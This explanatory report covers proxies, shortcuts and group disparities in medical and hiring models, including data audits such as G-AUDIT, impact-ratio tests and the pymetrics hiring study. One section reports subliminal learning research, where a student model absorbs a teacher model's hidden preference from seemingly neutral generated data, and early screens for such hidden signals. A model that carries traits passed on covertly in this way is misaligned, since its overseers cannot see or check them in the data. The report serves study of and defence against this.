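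These models were deliberately crude, each using one kind of test, so the figures do not mean that a good clinical model could do without the test results. A doctor's worry also does not fully explain the link with survival. Early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, but this accounted for only part of the link, and some blood values follow a daily rhythm. The problem is still current, and *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists among the biases in its own data that sicker patients have more tests and that doctors often order tests because they already suspect something.

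A model need not ignore when or why a doctor ordered a test. Agniel and colleagues want researchers to model this information explicitly, because an order at 4 am reflects a physician's experience and intuition, which the record seldom contains in any other form. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist also wants to know who asked for an X-ray and why, and they see no reason to deny a model the same information. Using it seems right when the model's output goes to someone who will combine it with their own judgement, but not when the output replaces the judgement that produced the signal. If doctors stop worrying about patients with low scores, they order fewer tests at night, and the scores stay low because those tests are missing.

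### Race in medical images

In both of these cases someone could at least suggest a mechanism. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) looked hard for one but did not find it. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

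The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, made little difference. The models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

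Later work has explained part of this. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in the shades of grey rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns and colleagues could identify race from a count of how many pixels had each shade. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the technical settings for taking and processing the image affect the prediction. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, concludes that non-biological factors largely drive the prediction. "Largely" may be too strong. Gichoya and colleagues found that models could still predict race among images from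 one type of machine and one hospital, and a model doesn't necessarily rely on a given difference between two sets of images.

A more practical question is whether models built to diagnose disease use race. This matters for many products. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* notes that 671 of the 882 AI-enabled devices the US regulator had approved by May 2024 were for radiology. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to infer race, although their experiments tested only whether models have that ability. Sutariya and Petersen reply that a model that can infer race does not necessarily use it. When they tried to read race from the internal features of a finished diagnosis model, the AUC was only 0.64 at one hospital and 0.62 at a second. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC at the second hospital to 0.59 and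 barely affected diagnosis, but it had no effect at the first hospital.

However, Inside Precision Medicine describes a study in which the models that were best at predicting demographic information were also the worst at diagnosing certain groups. This correlation across models could arise even if none of them used race to diagnose.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly worse at ranking the patients of one race by how likely they were to have the condition. But the racial groups differed in how often patients without the condition scored above the threshold for a positive result. This difference was significant in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without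 the condition, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. A model can rank patients equally well within each group and still produce this difference if it gives one group higher scores throughout.

Lotfinia and colleagues found the same differences when they replaced the trained part of the model that converts images into numbers with an untrained, random one. The differences therefore don't depend on anything that part had learned about race. A hospital that knew only that its model could recognise race would not have known whether its patients were at risk. It could have found out by counting false alarms and missed cases for each group, without an explanation of how the model works.

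### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful. In his view, carefully testing whether a system is accurate at a stated task protects patients better than demanding that somebody explain it.

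The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite in the same year, saying that people should build models they can read from the start when the decisions are high-stakes. In her view, explaining an opaque model afterwards requires a second, simpler model, which must be wrong somewhere or it could replace the first. She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure.

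The pneumonia data support her on that last point. The readable model of Caruana and colleagues had an AUC of 0.857, slightly ahead of two less readable methods at 0.846 and 0.849. On images, however, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretable machine learning* that complicated models generally predict better, but people are less able to describe what those models have learned. Insisting on a readable model in such cases can also lead to deaths. So could the choice made in the 1990s, since an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86 means misjudging more patients.

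If "a stated task" means the decision the hospital will actually make, London's standard would have kept the pneumonia model out of admissions as well, so the asthma case does not refute it. The network passed its accuracy tests even though it would have killed people, because those tests covered the wrong task. A high AUC on old records does not test the effect of acting on the predictions. Researchers do test the effect of acting when they establish that aspirin works by giving it to some people and not to others.

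Rudin's side can answer this with the asthma case. Someone reading the rules found the problem before any patient came to harm, whereas a trial could have exposed it only by sending people with asthma home. That is a strong reason to prefer a readable model wherever it is nearly as accurate.

Being able to read a model offers only limited protection, however. The 1990s project had a readable model but still missed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues noticed these two effects only two decades later. People notice patterns that surprise them and can miss others. A readable model also doesn't explain why a pattern holds. In the 2015 model, the risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and activity, and that doctors may treat the very old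 differently, but they don't know, and the second jump may not be real.

Some researchers now use outside knowledge to constrain a model before fitting it. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) uses published evidence to choose the predictors of death from heart disease and, for many of them, to restrict the direction or size of the effect. For models trained at a single hospital, this raised the average AUC at 32 other hospitals from 0.656 to 0.725. The method helps only where good evidence exists. It would not have fixed the pneumonia model, because forcing asthma to raise the predicted risk is correct for a patient at home but wrong for one in intensive care.

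Whether to rely on a pattern depends on the decision it would be used for, which people can examine even when they can't explain the pattern. Neither an accuracy score nor a readable formula is enough to make that choice.

### A procedure, applied to one hospital

An organisation can ask four questions before relying on such a pattern. Would the pattern still hold if people acted on it? Does it depend on existing treatment or local habit? Does it track a protected attribute? Who bears the consequences of its errors? The answers can differ between two uses of the same model, so each use needs its own assessment.

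Suppose a hospital has bought a model to flag ward patients who may get worse within a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume it flags exactly those patients who had a blood test ordered between midnight and 4 a.m. The pattern is accurate and holds among patients with the same pulse and blood pressure. Staff have suggested that it comes from nurses' worries, the ward's routine or daily changes in the blood, but nobody can tell which. Managers want to give flagged patients an extra nurse visit and save money by cutting overnight checks for everyone else. Past records show the following.

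| | Speak the staff's language | Need an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,600 | 400 |
| Got worse | 160 | 40 |
| Got worse and had a flag | 96 | 12 |
| Stayed stable but had a flag | 144 | 18 |

Extra visits give staff no reason to order fewer tests at night, so the pattern should still hold if the hospital uses it to schedule them. If the visits work, flagged patients will start to look safer in the records, as patients with asthma did, so the hospital will need to record the visits to keep anyone from misreading the improvement. If the hospital instead uses the pattern to cut checks, staff will have fewer chances to notice that a patient looks ill and order the test. More sick patients would then go unflagged, and the hospital would take the missing flags as a sign of safety. This rules out cutting checks, whatever the answers to the other questions.

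The pattern depends on local habit, even if nobody knows which habit. If the laboratory moved its routine blood tests to 3 am, almost every patient would have a flag the next morning. The hospital can rely on the pattern only while the routine stays the same, so whoever sets the routine has to know the model depends on it. A sister hospital can't assume the pattern holds at its own site.

In each group, one in ten patients got worse, but the flag caught 60% of those who speak the staff's language and only 30% of those who need an interpreter. Language is closely tied to ethnicity and national origin, and many countries prohibit discrimination on those grounds. Perhaps a patient who can't describe a new pain at 2 am is less likely to get a test, but the hospital doesn't have to confirm that before acting on the difference.

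Checking only flagged patients would have missed this, because 40% of them got worse in either group. The errors that matter are among unflagged patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that wrongly calling a patient healthy on an X-ray leads to no treatment when the patient needs it most. Here 92 patients got worse without a flag, and 28 of them (30%) needed an interpreter, although such patients make up only 20% of the ward. If the hospital uses the flags to add visits, those 92 get the care they would have had anyway, and the 162 false alarms cause some lost sleep and take up some of the nurses' time. If it uses them to cut checks on unflagged patients, all 92 lose care shortly before they need it.

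The hospital should therefore approve the extra visits, provided that they do not take nurses' time away from checks on other patients. It should also schedule an overnight check, with an interpreter on the phone, for the patients whom the flag often misses. It should reject the proposal to cut checks. If managers still want the saving, they need evidence of what happens to patients whom nurses check less often, and accuracy on the existing records, however high, cannot provide it.

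## Checking the training data for proxies and shortcuts

In the cases so far, somebody had already noticed a suspect pattern, but an organisation with raw data and no particular suspicion has to look for one. It can start before anyone trains a model, because the proxies and shortcuts are already in the data. The steps that take the least effort should come first, since they determine what the statistical tests can find later.

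### Working through the file

The check starts with recording who or what filled in each column, at what stage and why. At the call-centre firm, software extracted the employment gaps, a machine scored the typing test, and recruiters decided the label. If the firm then asks which recruiter worked there in which years, it may learn that one of them set aside CVs with gaps, which it could not have learned from a statistical test.

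The next step is to list the attributes to test, which should go beyond the columns in the file. The list should include attributes of people, such as sex, age, ethnicity, disability and first language. It should also include attributes of the recording process, which are easier to forget, such as the branch, the recruiter, the version of the application form, the year and the make of scanner. Protected attributes belong on the list even if the model will never receive them, because nobody can identify a proxy for sex without data on people's sex.

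Blank cells need a separate check because they can reveal the outcome. Suppose the firm's interview-date column is empty for everyone the recruiter rejected on paper. An empty cell then predicts "not hired" perfectly. A model would learn this and do very well on held-back records, but it would give every new applicant a low score because none of them has had an interview yet. Most blanks predict the outcome less reliably, so staff should count them separately for each group and each outcome, and avoid filling them with zeros. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) mark any field that a data source never collected so that nobody mistakes the gap for a clinical finding. They also investigate unusual records rather than assuming they are wrong.

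Testing each attribute on the list is worthwhile only after that. The test checks whether the attribute predicts the label and whether a model could infer the attribute from the inputs it will receive.

### What remains after deleting a column

Deleting the column that records the group does less than people might expect to stop a model from discriminating by group.

Three traits that appear on application forms, say a type of school, a sport and a kind of postcode, might each be held by 70% of one group of 1,000 people and 30% of another. A single trait is a fairly weak clue, because someone who has it has a 70% chance of belonging to the first group. If the traits are independent within each group, so that having one makes a person no more likely to have another, 343 people in the first group have all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343), compared with only 27 in the second (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3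 = 0.027). Someone with all three therefore has a 343 in 370 chance, or about 93%, of belonging to the first group.

Now suppose that recruiters used to hire 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and that the traits have nothing to do with the job. A model trained on those decisions without the group column gives these scores.

| Traits held | People in first group | People in second group | Chance of being in first group | Model's score |
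|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 343 | 27 | 93% | 59% |
| Two | 441 | 189 | 70% | 54% |
| One | 189 | 441 | 30% | 46% |
| None | 27 | 343 | 7% | 41% |

If the firm invites everyone who scores above 50%, it invites 784 people from the first group and 216 from the second. The recruiters' rates were 60% and 40%, while the model's are 78% and 22%, even though it was not given anyone's group. The gap widens because the cut-off turns modest differences in score into a yes or a no.

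Deleting one of the three traits as well doesn't help much, since someone with the other two still has an 84% probability of belonging to the first group. More traits make the guess more accurate. With 21, anyone who assigned people to the first group if they had at least 11 would be right 97% of the time. Traits in real data overlap, so they reveal less than this. If the same people always had all three traits, the three together would reveal no more than one. But a commercial file may have hundreds of columns, so together they may still reveal which group someone belongs to.

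Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An used public records from 130 US hospitals to predict which patients with diabetes would soon be readmitted, and kept race out of the model. The share of patients the model flagged still differed by 20.6 percentage points between racial groups. Proxies may not explain all of that difference, because actual readmission rates may also differ between groups. When they reweighted the records and marked missing values explicitly, the difference fell to 12.4 points, but error rates became less equal across the groups. The same changes made the difference slightly larger on a second dataset, of insurance claims.

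### How G-AUDIT ranks the suspects

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have turned the two-part test into a procedure called G-AUDIT. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) illustrates the kind of problem G-AUDIT is for with a collection of skin photographs from two clinics that used different cameras. One clinic mostly saw people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cases. One of the clinics also often placed a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, and then do badly on a photograph from a patient's phone.

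Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call the first quantity utility. It measures how much knowing an attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. Utility is the mutual information MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A), where A is the attribute, Y is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

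Suppose two clinics each supplied 500 photographs, and 40% of the first clinic's show cancer, compared with 10% of the second's. Overall, 25% show cancer, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces the average entropy to 0.72 bits, so the clinic has a utility of about 0.09. An auditor shouldn't dismiss an attribute because its utility looks low, since even a fourfold difference in cancer rates gives a small value here. G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of categories, because an attribute with many categories can appear to predict the label by chance.

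To be a shortcut, an attribute must have detectability as well as utility. The model receives a photograph and no clinic name, so it can exploit the clinic only if the photograph reveals it. To estimate detectability, the auditor splits the dataset into parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the attribute from the input, and uses it to predict the attribute for the part left out. The auditor repeats this until every record has a prediction from a network that never trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

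The label can distort this estimate. A tumour changes how the photograph looks, so a network might predict the high-risk clinic by detecting cancer. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks for malignant and benign images. But in other datasets the input causes the label, and splitting the data by label would create a false link. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of death from either injury or disease. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in patients generally. For such datasets, the auditor trains on all the records together.

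An attribute that scores high on both measures may be a proxy or shortcut. It may also be something the model should use, such as the shape of a tumour, so somebody who knows the subject has to review the ranking.

Neither number measures how much damage a shortcut could do, so G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration. The auditor adds an artificial attribute that any model can detect, such as a watermark in a fixed place, and at first puts it on every malignant image and no benign one, which gives a utility of 1. The auditor then weakens the link by adding or removing the watermark in randomly chosen images, and trains a new model at each strength.

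The auditor tests each model twice, once with the watermark still linked to cancer and once with the link reversed, so that only the benign images carry the watermark. The drop in AUC between the tests is the largest that a shortcut of that utility should cause, and the auditor can look up each real attribute on the resulting curve.

This is a rough ceiling rather than a forecast, because a camera's traces are harder to see than a watermark, and the link between camera and cancer is unlikely to be exactly reversed at a new clinic. A model may also rely on several shortcuts at once, which a test with one watermark doesn't cover.

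### Skin photographs, doctors' notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues first audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, for the task of telling malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
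| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The size of an image has no medical connection with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could still recover the original size, so some trace of it must remain in the picture. According to the calibration, a shortcut as useful as image size or year could lower a model's AUC by about 0.2. Age predicts cancer nearly as well as those two, but a model would struggle to infer it from a close-up of skin.

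The zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not predict malignancy in this collection, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut. G-AUDIT does not measure whether a model would find cancer equally well on all skin colours, so the zero does not rule out worse performance on some.

The second audit used 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, which depends heavily on context. For example, "claims" casts doubt on a patient who "claims to brush their teeth", but is neutral in a note about insurance claims. For two of the three kinds of stigmatising language, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so a model is more likely to use the specialty as a shortcut. However, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in this dataset were female, and about 95% of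 the paediatric patients were Black. A model that gave lower scores to notes from those departments would therefore still treat patients differently by sex and race.

For the third audit, the researchers searched 34,386 records of intensive-care patients, each with 40 features, for shortcuts a model could use to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature, which the file recorded as a negative number. Like a blood test at 4 am, a missing measurement may reflect how the staff assessed the patient or how the ward worked, and either could differ at another hospital. The worst-case loss again reached 0.2 for some attributes.

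Finding that an attribute is detectable shows little in a table like this one, since many of the attributes are themselves inputs. But the intensive-care data also let the researchers check the method. They estimated detectability with six kinds of model and compared the results with how easily they could recover each attribute from a neural network already trained to predict death. The rankings agreed well, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. An audit of the data can therefore give a fair idea of what a model will pick up before anyone builds it.

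### What the ranking leaves out

G-AUDIT can test only the attributes on the auditor's list. The skin-image audit had no column for rulers, so it could detect them only indirectly, if the images with rulers also shared a size or a year. Somebody had to look at the photographs to identify the rulers directly. Missing data also limited Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, who planned to correct for changes over time but couldn't, partly because the public data did not record the year or the hospital.

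G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss columns that look harmless separately but are informative together, as the three traits were. An auditor who suspects a particular combination should merge those columns into one attribute and test that too.

A model will not necessarily use an attribute that ranks highly. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) found that chest X-ray models learned some information about patients' ages without being trained to. Among models that had learned about the same amount, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when age and disease were unrelated in the training data, and by 47% when the sick patients in that data were about 11 years older than the others.

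Brown and colleagues test whether a model's unfairness depends on an attribute by retraining the model many times with more or less information about that attribute and checking whether the unfairness changes too. In a model for detecting enlarged hearts, unfairness between Black and White patients rose with the amount of racial information. In a skin model that was worse at recognising acne in older people, changing the amount of age information made no systematic difference to the unfairness. An organisation that had blamed a shortcut for the acne result would have worked on the wrong problem.

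Detectors also raise false alarms. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 of them on artificial data that contained no shortcut, and three reported one every time. Requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms but also missed the weakest real shortcuts, which only five detected. An organisation can try a similar check on its own file by shuffling an attribute's values among the records. This breaks any real link to the attribute, so a detector that still reports a shortcut is no use for that file.

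G-AUDIT does not check whether the label measures the right thing, so it would not flag an algorithm that predicts cost in place of illness. AEquity, a tool from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, can help detect this problem. It takes a small sample with equal numbers from each group and trains a network to compress the records and rebuild them. It measures how quickly the errors shrink as the sample grows, and uses this to estimate how many records the network needs to learn each group. If the network needs very different numbers for two groups with the same label, the label may mean something different for each group.

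*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tested AEquity on the cost data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, using a sample of 1,024 patients. Among patients at high risk by total cost, one racial group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. Among those at high risk by number of chronic conditions, the groups did not differ significantly. This result favoured using the number of chronic conditions as the label, which Obermeyer and colleagues had preferred on medical grounds.

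However, it only helps to choose between recorded labels, and it can't explain why groups differ. Preferring the label on which groups look most alike is also only a rule of thumb, because the course of an illness may really vary more in one group than in another.

Organisations can also use AEquity to choose which group to collect more data from. On chest X-rays, choosing data this way reduced the difference in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. The 29% reduction was for consolidation, in which fluid or other matter fills part of the lung. There the model became slightly more equal but performed worse for both groups, with AUC falling from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

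### Training examples written by another model

All these checks assume that someone who knew where to look could see a problem in the data. That may not hold for text that a language model has generated, which developers increasingly use for training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model with a preference for cats generates sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is then more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, even though none of its training examples mention cats.

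One proposed explanation is that a preference that makes one word more likely also slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated words and digits, so the teacher's numbers differ very slightly from those another model would write. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers can pick up the preference as a side effect.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, and it vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before a conversation. The model Qwen originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers if the system prompt was the same as in training,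 but in only 12.9% if there was none.

This offers a deployer limited reassurance, because LoRA is a common way to adapt a bought-in model and a company may well keep the same system prompt from training to daily use. A test under a different prompt could then miss a preference that appears in daily use. The effect also extends beyond numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new kinds of training material, including news summaries and worked answers to common-sense questions, and found that animal preferences passed to the student in all eight. These experiments also used LoRA, so they do not change the finding about full retraining.

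An organisation can at least extend the first step of its check to this kind of data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the traits a student model picks up depend on the model that generated the data and the prompts it received. The file's history should therefore record both. If the provider can't supply them, the deployer would have to take the data on trust.

Screening for hidden signals is at an early stage. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried a statistical score on datasets that contained no openly harmful content for ordinary safety filters to catch. The score only partly detected the hidden social biases. A flag from such a screen is a good reason to reject or investigate a dataset, but a dataset that passes may still carry a bias, so the organisation also has to test the finished model.

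## Measuring outcomes by group where the system is used

Checks on the training data show what a model could learn. Each group's outcomes also depend on who applies, where the organisation sets the cut-off and what staff do with the output, so the organisation has to measure those outcomes while the system is in use. This takes five steps.

1. Fix the decision to measure and the unit of analysis, which is the set of cases within which to compare groups.
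2. Obtain data on which group each person belongs to.
3. Compute each group's selection rate and, if reliable outcomes exist, its error rates.
4. Test whether chance could explain the differences.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons if there are many.

The last three steps are mostly arithmetic. The first two involve choices that can reverse the answer.

### One job or all of them

At the call-centre firm, the model gives a score, the firm invites everyone above 50%, and recruiters later make offers. The gap between men and women may differ at each stage. A provider can usually measure only the score or the recommendation, while the deployer can measure every stage. The deployer should look at both the stage the model controls and the final offers, since interviewers may narrow or widen a gap that the model creates.

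The unit of analysis is easier to get wrong. Suppose the firm now uses models to screen applicants for two jobs, and 200 men and 200 women apply for each.

| Job | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| Phone support | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Data entry | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Women and men are invited at the same rate overall, but a woman who applies for phone support has two thirds of a man's chance of an invitation, and other women's success in data entry doesn't help her. The comparison should cover people competing for the same thing, usually one job at one employer.

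### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. It is 40/60, or 0.67, for women in phone support and for men in data entry. In the firm's original hiring file, where the model invited 45% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women was 0.78.

Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, adopted the rule with other agencies in 1978 as part of a set of guidelines. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the same law might apply to AI selection tools.

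The rule's official standing is now in doubt, though its ratio remains a convenient measure either way. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on unequal outcomes are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and according to National Law Review the official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

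A ratio alone can mislead when numbers are small. If a job attracts ten men and ten women and the firm invites five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, but one or two different applicants could have changed it. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between the selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

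Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups together. If the groups really have the same chance, z goes beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other only about once in 20 times. In phone support, p is 0.5 and the bottom line of the formula comes to 0.05, so z is 0.20/0.05 = 4, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 times. For the job with 20 applicants, z is only 0.9. (With so few people an exact test, such as Fisher's, is safer, but it would give the same verdict.)

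An organisation has to judge a gap's size and significance together. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 2.8, even though the ratio of 0.96 looks harmless. The more tempting mistake is to dismiss a large gap because it isn't statistically significant. If only 30 men and 30 women had applied for phone support, rates of 60% and 40% would give a z of 1.5, and a manager might report that the test found nothing. But the gap would be as large as before, and the firm would have too few applicants to distinguish it from chance. It could add earlier rounds of hiring for the same job, as long as the model and the cut-off hadn't changed.

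The ratio also depends on which outcome the organisation counts. If a firm selects 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.95, yet people in the second group are twice as likely to be rejected. When a screening step lets nearly everybody through, the organisation should compare rejection rates too.

An organisation with hundreds of jobs has a further problem, because about one test in 20 will look significant even if nothing is wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by ranking the results. Suppose the firm tests ten jobs and the six smallest p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030 and 0.040. All six are below the usual 0.05. The correction compares the smallest with 0.005, the second with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050 for the tenth. It then finds the last result that is within its limit and flags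 every job up to that point, which here means the first three. In the long run, no more than about 5% of the jobs it flags should be false alarms. It also misses some real gaps, so a firm deciding where to look more closely may prefer the uncorrected list.

### Four million job applications

Pooling hid differences on a large scale in the records of the hiring-test company pymetrics. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The company recommended applicants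 who scored above 0.5, and employers were likely to reject the rest without further consideration.

So the label was, in effect, "resembles the people who already work here", and a model could learn any pattern peculiar to one employer's staff. The games contained no names, schools or hobbies that might suggest race. The company also tried to remove group differences from every model before using it. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of the models and found that the training procedure did constrain them to avoid adverse impact.

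Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact wherever a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was still significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.46% | 0.82% |
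| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.62% | 25.87% |

In the pooled data, every group comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics had also found in its earlier analysis. But about one in ten individual positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Grouping positions by broad occupation was still too coarse, since the average ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains how pooling hides these differences using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Auditors could easily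 make the same pooling mistake, since the official example calculation for New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different employers.

The 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions that had enough data on race, not of all 1,746 positions. Before the correction, the test flagged 136 positions, or 17.6%, which is more than chance can plausibly explain. Among White applicants, the most selected group overall, the uncorrected test flagged 1.9% of positions, which gives a rough idea of the background level.

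Part of the jump from 10.62% of positions to 25.87% of applications is probably statistical, because a gap of a given size is more likely to reach significance in a position with many applicants, so the flagged positions will tend to be the large ones. The shortfall is a better guide to the harm. If the flagged positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward, about 7% of all those they made. For Asian applicants the shortfall was 29,320, or just under 4%. Stanford HAI's summary describes the quarter of applications as a quarter of Black applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one flagged position.

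Splitting the groups by both race and gender revealed more adverse impact. Only 1.75% of positions had adverse impact on women as a whole, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. The second figure may overstate the problem, because each small group was compared with the most selected of several small groups, and the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high.

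The cause of the gaps is unknown. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and they couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Pymetrics may have equalised the groups on its training sample while the people who applied for a particular job differed from that sample, but the study does not test this. It also does not support the summary's claim that such tools "increase racial bias", because it has no data on what the same employers would have done without them.

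Some people were also not recommended for any position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten, though only 522 people applied to ten, so the 4% is about 20 people. Both rates are higher than they would be if each decision were independent of the others. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers sharing a vendor, and note that it did not appear in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. That comparison seems weak, because the experimenters made their invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and a weak candidate may be rejected by ten employers even if they don't share a vendor. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is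 left without a job but not how many people are.

### When nobody recorded the group

About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no race on record, either because they declined to answer or because the employer did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues could not count affected applicants whose race was missing, and they could not test positions where too few applicants gave their race, so they expect that they underestimated the total amount of adverse impact. They are right about the total, but the 10.62% is a share, and it could be too high or too low if the positions with enough data were unusual.

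Asking people is still the best option when the law allows it, but the answers can mislead if people's willingness to respond is related to the outcome. Suppose an employer selects 60% of White applicants for a job and 80 of 200 Black applicants (40%), a ratio of 0.67. If 60 of the 80 successful Black applicants state their race but only 60 of the 120 unsuccessful ones do, the selection rate for Black applicants appears to be 60 out of 120, or 50%. If White applicants' answers are unrelated to the outcome, the ratio rises to 0.83 and the job passes. An organisation should ask before it decides, keep the answers away from the people deciding, and publish the response rate alongside the result. US employers may collect less of this data if the EEOC goes ahead with a plan to drop its workforce reporting rules, though the employment law firm Littler notes that some states would still require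 employers to report.

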